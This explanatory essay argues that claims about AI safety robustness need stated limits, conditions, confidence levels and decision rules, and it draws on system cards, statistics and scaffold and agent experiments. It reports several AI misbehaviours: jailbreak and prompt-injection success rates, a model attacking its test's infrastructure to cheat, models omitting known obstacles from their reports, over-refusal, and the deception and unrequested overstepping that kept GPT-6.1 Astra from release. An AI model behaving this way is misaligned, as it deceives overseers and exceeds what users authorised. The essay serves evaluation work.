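# Specifying How Much an AI System's Safety Behaviour May Degrade When Conditions Change

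## What it means for safety behaviour to degrade

Developers want an AI assistant to refuse to help with crimes, keep to the task its user has authorised, and tell the truth about what it has done, all without turning away people who ask for something harmless. This conduct is the assistant's safety behaviour. Before release, a developer measures it by running the assistant on a set of test cases and counting the ones that go wrong. The result holds for the conditions of the test. After release, the language, the users or the software around the assistant may differ from those in the test. If a larger share of cases then goes wrong, the safety behaviour has degraded.

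Some degradation is probably unavoidable, and other branches of engineering accept it within stated limits. A resistor's data sheet, for example, gives the amount its resistance may drift over a specified range of temperatures. A developer could write a similar specification for an AI system, with a number for the largest acceptable rise in failures, a list of the conditions it covers and a stated degree of confidence. Writing one requires some specialised terms, most of them from statistics.

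### When the conditions change

A developer might test an assistant in English, in a plain chat window. A wholesaler in Lucknow might then use it to answer customers in Hindi and connect it to the firm's e-mail and order database. The test results show how the assistant behaved in the chat window, and they are at best a hint of how it will behave for the wholesaler.

Statisticians call any difference between the conditions in which people tested a system and those in which they use it a distribution shift. The distribution is how often each kind of case turns up. Much of the research literature measures the shift from training conditions instead of test conditions. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), for instance, defines "natural prompt distribution shift" as a measurable change in what users type after release, relative to the prompts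 in the model's instruction fine-tuning (the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests). For a safety limit, the test is the better starting point because the developer's number comes from it.

The leading companies also have gaps like the one in Lucknow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test for harmful replies in seven languages, including Hindi. But the company's automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another for misconduct in simulated scenarios, runs mostly in English. The company acknowledges that the audit therefore gives too little weight to misconduct that is more likely in other languages.

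The most visible change in Lucknow is in the inputs. Customers write in Hindi, some of it in Latin letters, and they ask about credit and late deliveries. A change in inputs is called covariate shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives an example from outside language models. A model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Part of a drop like this can arise because Maryland has more people of the kind the model already predicted poorly, or people of a kind that was rare in the training data.

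Inputs can also shift when the groups among them stay the same but their proportions change, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls sub-population shift. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of English cases and 5% of Hindi ones. If 90% of cases are English and the rest Hindi, the overall failure rate is 1.4%. If 60% are Hindi and the rest English, it is 3.4%, even though the assistant's behaviour in each language has not changed.

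A less visible change is in which response is correct. The wholesaler treats its discounts as confidential, so the model should now decline a request to list them all, even though the developer's graders would have wanted it answered. In the employment example, the equivalent would be two people with the same demographic profile but different chances of having a job because they live in different states. Researchers call this concept shift or outcome shift. Safety rules often change in this way. Unlike Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, so a refusal that was correct under the old rules now counts as excessive caution. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic also counts partial help toward a harmful end as harmful, even if the model does not complete the task. A stricter rule can raise the failure rate even when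 the model has not changed.

The wholesaler has also changed the system. Cai and colleagues compare one fixed model on two populations, but a language-model product is rarely fixed. The same model may run with or without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), with different tools, and inside different scaffolds (software that splits tasks, calls tools or combines answers). Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in two configurations. It found that 99.53% of responses were harmless on claude.ai, the company's consumer product, with its system prompt. The figure was 94.67% through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, with no system prompt. The newer pair of models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), is again a single model with two sets of safeguards.

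Configuration can matter far more than that. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of an OpenAI model, all using the same checkpoint, on requests for help evading biological screening. The variants with full production safeguards always refused. An early variant without the system-level classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Testing only the full product would have missed the early variant's weakness.

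All three changes fit into one formula. Write the failure rate as

F = Σ p(x) · r(x),

where p(x) is the share of cases with input x, and r(x) is the probability that the system's response to x breaks the rule in force. New users alter p. A new policy alters r by moving the line between right and wrong responses, and a new configuration alters r by changing the responses themselves. In practice they arrive together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes dialects, tools, laws and adversarial styles of prompting among the things that can shift for a language model. It also includes the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

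The distinction matters because these changes call for different evidence. If only the proportions of familiar cases have changed, a developer can reweight old test results to match the new mix, as in the English and Hindi sum above. If the rule has changed, someone has to grade the responses again. Some cases also have no counterpart in the old test. Cai and colleagues can separate a change in inputs from a change in correct answers only over inputs common to both populations. The English chat test contains no cases in which the assistant could send an e-mail, so the developer can't get a failure rate for e-mail by reweighting its results and has to run new tests.

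### From a behaviour to a failure rate

A failure rate is the share of relevant cases in which the system does the unsafe thing being counted. Measuring it requires carefully defining which cases are relevant and what the judge should count.

For harmful requests, the relevant cases are prompts that a well-behaved system would not help with. Anthropic draws them from 16 policy areas and reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". The failure rate is the remainder, so a harmless response rate of 94.67% means a failure rate of 5.33%. Measuring harmlessness this way differs slightly from counting refusals. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and flagged many such responses, even where the model had discouraged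 drug use.

Over-refusal needs a different set of cases: requests on sensitive subjects that deserve an answer. A refusal counts as a failure in these cases. Fable 5.1 refused none of these prompts on the bare API and 0.34% of them on claude.ai, the configuration that gave fewer harmful replies. The difference is tiny, but over-refusal still needs a limit, because a system that refuses everything would meet a specification that limits only harmful replies.

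Staying within authorised tasks matters most once a system has tools. Anthropic measures "ignoring explicit constraints", where the model disregards limits set by its user or operator, and "reckless tool-use", where it takes consequential steps that go beyond the request and may be hard to undo. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has a section on obeying restrictions. These measures are not always rates. In Anthropic's audit, a judge model scores each session out of 10, and the company publishes the average. It warns that the absolute values partly reflect the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. To get a failure rate from such a test, a developer would have to set a score above which a session counts as a failure, then count the sessions that exceed it.

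Honesty is even harder to measure. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a classifier that flags episodes in which the model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. It flagged 0.18% of episodes in the environments Anthropic used to compare models. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so this figure is more likely too low than too high. Models can also leave things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. To count such an omission, the judge has to establish what the model knew as well as what it wrote.

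Degradation is the failure rate in one condition minus the failure rate in a reference condition, the setting against which others are measured. With claude.ai as the reference, the failure rate for Fable 5.1 rises from 0.47% to 5.33% on the bare API, a degradation of 4.86 percentage points. The same change is also a relative increase of 1,034%, so a limit should always state its unit.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two tests are comparable. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of harmful tasks when it had tools for operating a computer, a failure rate of 14.29%. This is about nine percentage points above the 5.33%, but the difference is not necessarily due to the tools. The computer-use test has a different set of 112 tasks, about surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and these may be harder to recognise as harmful. To measure the tools' effect, a developer would have to give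 the model matching requests with and without them.

### The true rate and the measured rate

Every figure so far is a measured rate, the share of failures in one test. A specification is about the true rate, which is the share of failures among all the relevant cases that a condition would produce. Nobody can run all those cases, so a test can only estimate the true rate from a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different estimate.

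A small test shows how much difference this can make. Anthropic put 300 requests that broke its election rules to Mythos 5.1 and reports a harmless rate of 99.67%, with a margin of ±0.66%. That is one failure in 300, a measured failure rate of 0.33%. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one that comes from the luck of the sample. For a measured rate p and n independent cases, the usual estimate is

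√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0033 × 0.9967 / 300) ≈ 0.0033,

or 0.33 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, which here means ±0.65 points, very nearly the published margin. The "95%" describes the method: if one repeated the whole test many times and drew an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook method works poorly in this example because the lower end of the interval, 0.33 minus 0.65, is below zero, and a failure rate cannot be negative. With so few failures, it is better to calculate the interval directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures. The interval then runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so one failure in 300 is compatible with a true rate more than five times the measured one. Claude Opus 5 had no failures on the same single-turn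 test, but by the same calculation its true rate could still be up to about 1.2%.

Measuring degradation means comparing two estimated rates, so the result includes the sampling error of both. A confidence interval reflects that sampling error, but not the error from a judge who is too strict or too lenient. It also applies only to the kind of cases sampled, so a thousand more English prompts would narrow the interval for English without reducing the uncertainty about Hindi.

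### What a specification has to settle

Average performance can also hide large declines within groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point drop may not matter clinically, but accuracy may have fallen much more for some group of patients. Their method for finding such groups requires an expert to set the minimum group size and the tolerable amount of decay in advance. Without these limits, they argue, people would receive so many alarms about negligible changes that they would learn to ignore them.

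A specification for safety behaviour has more to fix in advance. A claim that an assistant is "robust across languages" leaves nearly all of these questions open:

1. Which behaviour does the specification cover, over which cases, and who or what is the judge?
2. Under which conditions does it apply (the declared conditions), for example Hindi and English, with and without access to e-mail?
3. Compared with what reference condition does the developer measure degradation?
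4. What is the limit, that is, the largest true failure rate or the largest true degradation that the developer will accept?
5. How confident must the developer be that the true value lies within the limit, given that the measured value is uncertain?
6. By what decision rule, fixed before the test, does a measured value and its uncertainty become a pass, a fail or a call for more testing?
7. Until when is the result valid, and which events, such as a new model version or a new tool, end it early?

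## What robustness claims leave unsaid

A buyer who asked these seven questions about a robustness claim would often get only two or three answers. Testing laboratories have similar trouble with the word "accuracy". *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from UKAS, the UK's laboratory accreditation body, gives the example of a requirement that scales weigh loads up to 4 kg "with an accuracy of 0.1 kg". This could mean that the reading is wrong by at most 0.1 kg, that the display moves in steps of 0.1 kg, or that the measurement uncertainty is 0.1 kg. Scales with a very fine display could meet the requirement in the second sense and still be wrong by half a kilogram.

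In the standard vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, accuracy is a quality with no established method for giving it a number. UKAS therefore tells laboratories to agree with the customer, before testing, what "accuracy" means in the requirement and how measurement uncertainty will affect the decision on whether the requirement is met.

"Robust" can mean either that a system rarely fails when conditions change or that its failure rate hardly changes. Suppose one assistant fails in 1% of English cases and 4% of Hindi ones, and another fails in 6% and 7%. The first is the better choice for someone who wants few failures in Hindi, and the second for someone who wants similar behaviour in both languages. Either vendor could call its product robust, and if last year's assistants failed in 10% of Hindi cases, both could also claim to be more robust than those.

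### Scores on shifted test sets

The ambiguity turns up inside a single research paper. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), took the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, noise and artificial snow, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error:

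mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [ Σ_s E(s,c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s,c) ],

where E(s,c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c. AlexNet scores 100% by construction. ResNet-50, a much better network, scores about 77%, so it makes fewer errors on damaged images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images. On that measure ResNet-50 scores about 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It is more robust if the word means a low failure rate and a little less robust if it means low degradation.

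The average can also hide poor performance in one condition. A network that made half as many errors as AlexNet on 14 kinds of damage, but one and a half times as many on snow, would have a mean corruption error of 57%. Its owner could truthfully report a large gain in average robustness, even though the network would be a poor choice for a car driven in snow.

Later benchmarks replaced artificial damage with naturally occurring differences. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten such datasets in *WILDS* (2021). In one, a network learns to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals and then classifies slides from a hospital not included in its training data. With standard training, average accuracy was 93.2% on patches the researchers had held back from the training slides and 70.3% on slides from the new hospital. This result comes closer to a specification than most because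 it includes a defined behaviour, a reference condition, a changed condition, a degradation of 22.9 percentage points and the spread between repeated training runs.

It sets no limit on the drop, though, and it covers only one test hospital. If a new training method raised the 70.3% to 80%, its inventors could fairly say that it improved robustness on this benchmark, but not what would happen in another hospital. To make a refutable claim about hospitals in general, they would have to state the kind of hospital it covers and the largest permitted drop, for example "no more than five points in at least nine out of ten hospitals that use these scanners", and then test it in many more hospitals.

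A further difficulty is that accurate networks tend to do better on shifted images too, so a high score there may reflect nothing more than general progress. Taori, Dave and colleagues dealt with this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. They called whatever a model achieved beyond that prediction its effective robustness:

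ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the ordinary test).

Suppose a model gets 76% on the ordinary test and 66% on the shifted one, where the curve predicts 63%. Its effective robustness is plus three points, even though its accuracy fell by ten. The measure is useful for testing whether a technique improves accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues used it on 204 models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial damage carried over very little to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped most.

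In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, which closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it. But CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet was an odd choice of reference condition. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) took into account accuracy on several ordinary test sets instead of one, and the apparent advantage of models like CLIP shrank. A specification has to name its reference condition, because changing it changed the result here even though the models and the shifted images stayed the same.

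### A definition and a law

The international vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The definition is meant to fix the meaning of a word, not to set a requirement, and no system could meet it literally, because "any circumstances" includes power cuts. A company that declares its product robust "as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" therefore tells its customers almost nothing. Before a test in Hindi, for example, could count against the claim, the company would have to replace "any circumstances" with a list, "level of performance" with a particular failure rate, and "maintain" with the largest rise in that rate it permits.

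Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Companies that break the Act can be fined. A general chat assistant is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a company can make it part of a high-risk system.

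Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" instead of setting a limit. There are reasons to leave the limit open, since one number could not suit both a tool that sorts job applications and one that controls a lift, and a number fixed in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. Article 13 is more specific. It requires a provider's instructions for use to include the level of accuracy and robustness against which the system was tested, and the known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. In effect, the provider must report a measured value and something like a list of conditions, but Article 13 doesn't specify how large a fall is too large or how sure the provider must be.

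The lawmakers expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, with the help of metrology bodies. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline. Most high-risk obligations were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

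Laboratories often have to work with standards that are incomplete in this way. According to UKAS, many published test standards contain no decision rule, and many don't cover measurement uncertainty. Some predate the modern framework for it, and others are deficient. The remedy is for the laboratory and its customer to agree on the missing parts in the contract. If a standard permits an error of ±0.6 °C but sets no limit on uncertainty, they can add that the expanded uncertainty, a range that usually has a 95% chance of containing the true value, must be no more than 0.10 °C. A provider could supplement Article 15 in the same way, but it would also have to add the permitted error, because Article 15 gives no number.

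### The wording of system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. System cards contain far more measurements than a law or a vocabulary could, but their summaries are often much less precise than the rest of the card.

The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more robust than its predecessors". Anyone with access to the models could test this comparison by running the same attacks on each. To make the comparison informative, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and half of those prompts came from an attacking model that had played no part in producing the training data.

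Estimates of how often Astra fails differ widely between tests. Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions and 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, in which malicious instructions are hidden in third-party material. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 indirect attacks of its own on a version with safeguards, and the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59%.

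These results correspond to failure rates from 0.01% to 8.5%, and all of them are used to support claims of robustness. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.085 gives a p of about 0.6%. But real attacks probably succeed nearly every time in some scenarios and never in others, so the 15-attempt figure can't be converted into a rate for single attempts. A claim that a later test could refute would have to give specific numbers, such as "within 15 attempts, attacks of this kind succeed in no more than 10% of scenarios, with 95% confidence".

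Even a rate of zero should be reported with the test's settings. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking part of the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test. Reasoning effort may well explain the gap, but the announcement doesn't state the level used, and a reader who saw only one of the two pages would not know that this setting may affect the result.

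A tester needs 299 independent trials without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Many runs on a few exercises would not count as independent, and they would provide no evidence about other temptations. To its credit, OpenAI writes that a zero rate on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and it expanded the card's discussion of this limitation six days after publication.

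Claims that nothing has got worse are harder to check than claims of improvement. OpenAI writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. In the tests with images, Astra's score for hateful content fell, though OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant. Chance could therefore explain the fall, but the deterioration could still be large, because even a large deterioration can fail to reach significance in a small enough test. A claim of "on par" needs a margin, which is the largest permitted difference from the reference, and a confidence interval for the difference that lies within that margin.

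The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, the two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Without a stated margin, "similarly" could mean a difference of half a point or five points. Mowshowitz also doubts that equal scores mean equal safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and if models increasingly behave well because they notice the test, an unchanged score may hide a decline in safety.

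The executive summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a different weakness. It describes safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. "Prevent" sounds absolute, so a single success should refute the claim, but the sentence does not identify the tasks. The body of the card is much more definite, since the degradation between claude.ai and the bare API can be calculated from its figures. It would still need a limit on that degradation.

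### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

OpenAI showed that it has some kind of limit when, in September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

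Holding back a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision to do so is much better evidence of a working standard than any adjective in a system card. But Jain's explanation, as Ray reports it, contains no failure rate, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a numerical standard that the model missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether the models released in November had to meet the same standard.

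*OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report in Chinese by 鲍, states that OpenAI judged two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to meet its alignment standard because they did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts across the full set of evaluations. If so, the standard may compare each model with its predecessor and permit no deterioration. Such a rule would be clear, and it could explain why GPT-6.1 Astra failed, since its predecessor had some very good scores, but this is a guess.

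A rule that requires only improvement is a weak guarantee to users because it sets no limit on the failure rate. GPT-6 Sol met such a rule, although it still got round restrictions in its environment in 28% of runs in one test at maximum effort, down from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in use should be lower, since the test leaves out the finished product's outer safeguards.

The reference figure can also change. For GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the original GPT-6 Astra card gives a failure rate of 64% on a test of respecting warnings, while 鲍 reports 34% from the later results. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations in between, and one figure may count attempts and the other successes. Either would be a legitimate reference, but a model that failed in 40% of cases would look much better than the first figure and worse than the second.

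Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found regressions in the November models' resistance to jailbreaks, adjusted the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, and partly made up the loss. OpenAI then released them, so it evidently considered the remaining regression acceptable, which is a normal engineering judgement. Writing down the acceptable amount beforehand would have let others check that judgement.

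The table shows which of the seven questions four of these claims answer.

| Question | WILDS hospital result | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI Act, Article 15 | "More robust" (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, cases and judge | Yes | No | Left to the provider | Yes, test by test |
| Conditions | One unseen hospital | "Any circumstances" | Partly, through Article 13 | Partly |
| Reference condition | The training hospitals | No | No | The previous models |
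| Limit | No | No change at all, if read literally | "Appropriate" | No |
| Confidence | Spread between training runs | No | No | Intervals for some tests |
| Decision rule | No | No | No | No |
| Period of validity | No | No | The whole lifecycle | No |

### In defence of loose claims

Not every robustness claim should have to pass this audit. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know which networks cope better with blur, and Taori and colleagues wanted to know which techniques deserve further work. Neither group was certifying a product. A limit on degradation would have added nothing to a ranking, and it might have discouraged people from trying promising methods that still performed poorly. In metrology too, UKAS points out that a laboratory need not issue a verdict unless the customer asks for one. It can report the measured value and let the customer decide whether that is good enough.

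Setting a numerical limit too early can also do harm. OpenAI deliberately built many of its tests from cases that earlier models got wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Separate classifiers also protect the finished product, so the 91.5% refusal rate does not mean that 8.5% of such attacks succeed against it. A limit based on that test would be open to the same misreading, and it would lose its meaning whenever OpenAI replaced the test with a harder one. Scores can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. Nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health questions because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration.

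These are good reasons to publish a measurement without a verdict, but weaker reasons to call a system "robust", which most readers will take as a verdict. A developer that isn't ready to set a limit can just report that the failure rate was 0.5% in one configuration and 5.3% in another. Stated margins are already used in machine learning. Singh and colleagues ask an expert to set the tolerable decay in advance, and the "suitability filter" of Pouget and colleagues (2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new data has fallen by more than a margin chosen beforehand.

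## How much safety behaviour changes between conditions

To choose a margin beforehand, a developer needs some idea of how large the changes usually are. Researchers can measure the changes by giving a model the same test items under different conditions. In the experiments below, they range from less than one percentage point to more than fifty, and some are improvements.

### The same questions through four configurations

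In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on 2,617 items from four established benchmarks. The benchmarks test for social bias, repeating popular falsehoods, sycophancy (here, siding with an opinion the user has expressed), and whether a model refuses the right requests. The last benchmark consists mostly of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

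Each model received the items directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") answer them, and a final call (the "reducer") combines the results.

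After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras registered the main hypotheses, the analysis and a margin of 2 percentage points in advance. The margin was the smallest difference Gringras thought could plausibly affect a decision to release.

Averaged over all the benchmarks, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% of the time under map-reduce. That is a degradation of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 items. The degradation was only 0.8 points each under ReAct and the critic, and both were within the margin in an equivalence test.

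The ReAct result offers limited reassurance because the scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras has data. The others were effectively a single call with some extra instructions. An agent that searches the web or runs code could behave quite differently.

The critic's small average effect comes from larger changes that partly cancelled out. Safe answers became 4.1 points more common on the test of popular falsehoods and 2.1 points more common on sycophancy, but 7.6 points less common on bias. The loss on bias came from questions whose passage contains the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the critic's instructions caused this drop. When Gringras used stern instructions to check for bias, the models more often replied that these questions could not be answered,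 even though they could. Milder instructions, with the same number of calls, changed accuracy on the bias test by less than 4 points. A specification that covers "use with a critic" should therefore include the critic's instructions.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce degradation to 5.6 points, so the finding doesn't depend on that model. But the benchmarks measure fairly mild kinds of failure, so we can't infer from the results how scaffolds affect more serious ones, such as helping with weapons.

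### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, which mattered a great deal because the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. It used one general prompt to split every kind of question. In the 150 runs that Gringras traced, the options appeared in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs that the workers received. The reducer received the full question, but it also had the workers' answers to work from.

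Suppose a passage that mentions a nurse and a builder is followed by the question of which one is bad at maths, with "cannot be determined" among the options. A worker that isn't given this option may pick one of the two people, and the reducer may then choose the matching letter.

To test this explanation, Gringras added the answer options to every worker's prompt and repeated 200 of the items with five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of what it had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing them. Still, much of the 7.3 points probably reflects a flaw in this way of splitting questions, which a programmer could fix without changing the model.

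Another small comparison, on 50 bias questions, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version built with LangChain, a software framework, in which the workers also see the original question. Both are called "map-reduce", so the name alone would be too vague for a list of declared conditions. A company running the worse version would get the extra failures whatever their cause.

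### The gap between question formats

Losing the options turns a multiple-choice question into an open one, so Gringras also measured the effect of format alone. Five of the models answered 220 items in both forms. In the open form, safe answers were 4.8 points more common on bias, 5.7 on popular falsehoods and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test included for comparison, correct answers were 9.2 points less common in the open form.

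These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are measurement effects, because the models stayed the same while the task and the scoring changed. The multiple-choice form lists the flattering answer among the options, and a program reads the letter the model picks. In the open form, the model writes its own answer and a judge model grades it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the scoring, and neither score is the model's "real" rate of sycophancy. Opus resisted sycophancy in 42.1% of multiple-choice answers and 75.0% of open ones, while GPT-5.2 did so in 57.1% and 60.0%, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format.

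Changing the test format could easily shift scores by more than a margin of a few points. If a developer tested the reference condition with multiple-choice questions and the new condition with open-ended ones, sycophancy could get 10 points worse and the comparison could still show an improvement. The developer has to use the same format for both conditions, preferably one that resembles actual use.

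### Agents that become safer as they work

Conditions can also change during a session. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, wrote 400 harmful requests for agents with access to tools such as e-mail, bank accounts and medical records. They gave each request to seven open-weight models, either as the first request of the session or after 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance. A judge model then classified each whole session by whether the agent had carried out the harmful request or tried to.

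All seven models were safer after twenty ordinary tasks than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B, the least safe, behaved safely in 5.7% of cases at the start, 38.8% after one task and 57.8% after twenty. The safest, a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, went from 82.9% to 91.8%. The gains ranged from 8.9 to 52.1 percentage points, far more than the variation between repeated runs.

The earlier requests seem to matter more than the agent's replies to them. When Sun and colleagues replaced the replies with random text, safety still rose, and in many models it rose more than with the real replies. The random text also made agents worse at ordinary tool use, so they may have been safer partly because they were less capable. With real replies, agents remained about as useful as before. Sun and colleagues suspect that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model more firmly in the role of an agent, which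 makes it more cautious.

Most safety benchmarks for agents present the harmful request first, when these models fail most often, so they overstate the failure rate later in the session. A developer who tested only after a warm-up would make the more dangerous mistake of understating the failure rate at the start. The choice of reference condition also determines whether there is any degradation to limit. Safety behaviour improves after twenty tasks if the reference is a fresh session, but if the reference is the twentieth task, opening a fresh session degrades Llama 3.1 8B's safety behaviour by 52 points.

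The effect was smaller on two existing benchmarks, averaging 23 points on one and 8 on the other. Sun and colleagues tested no closed models, partly because the filters around commercial systems would have hidden the model's own behaviour. The earlier tasks were also harmless, and an attacker who instead used them to lead up to a harmful request might well get the opposite result.

### When the safe answer changes

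In the experiments so far, the setting changed but the right answer stayed the same. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested what happens when new facts make the usual safe choice harmful. In one of their scenarios, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server and looks like the nightly archiving job, so the cautious choice is to leave it alone and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the process has altered thousands of files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names, so waiting is now the dangerous choice.

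The main test added an update of this kind to each of 351 multiple-choice dilemmas and measured how often a model kept its old answer, counting only items it had answered correctly before the update. The average over twelve models was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% for common-sense questions altered in a similar way. The difference shrank from about 17 percentage points to 12 in a comparison that used four of the models and matched the safety and other questions more closely in form and length.

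Good results before the update did not reliably predict behaviour after it. In dilemmas about scarce resources, every model initially chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but the share of original answers each kept after the update ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3 32B to 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The average failure rate on these dilemmas rose from 6.2% to 36.8%. Because this is concept shift, reweighting the original results could not have predicted it.

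However, keeping the old answer isn't always a defect. Choi and Kwon repeated the test on seven models with an added instruction about the source of the updates. The models kept 25.0% of old answers without the instruction, 22.5% when it described the update as verified, and 44.4% when it described the update as unverified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. An assistant that ignores an unverified message urging it to drop its usual precautions may be doing what its developer wants. A failure rate for such cases is hard to interpret until someone has decided which sources the assistant should believe.

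### After fine-tuning

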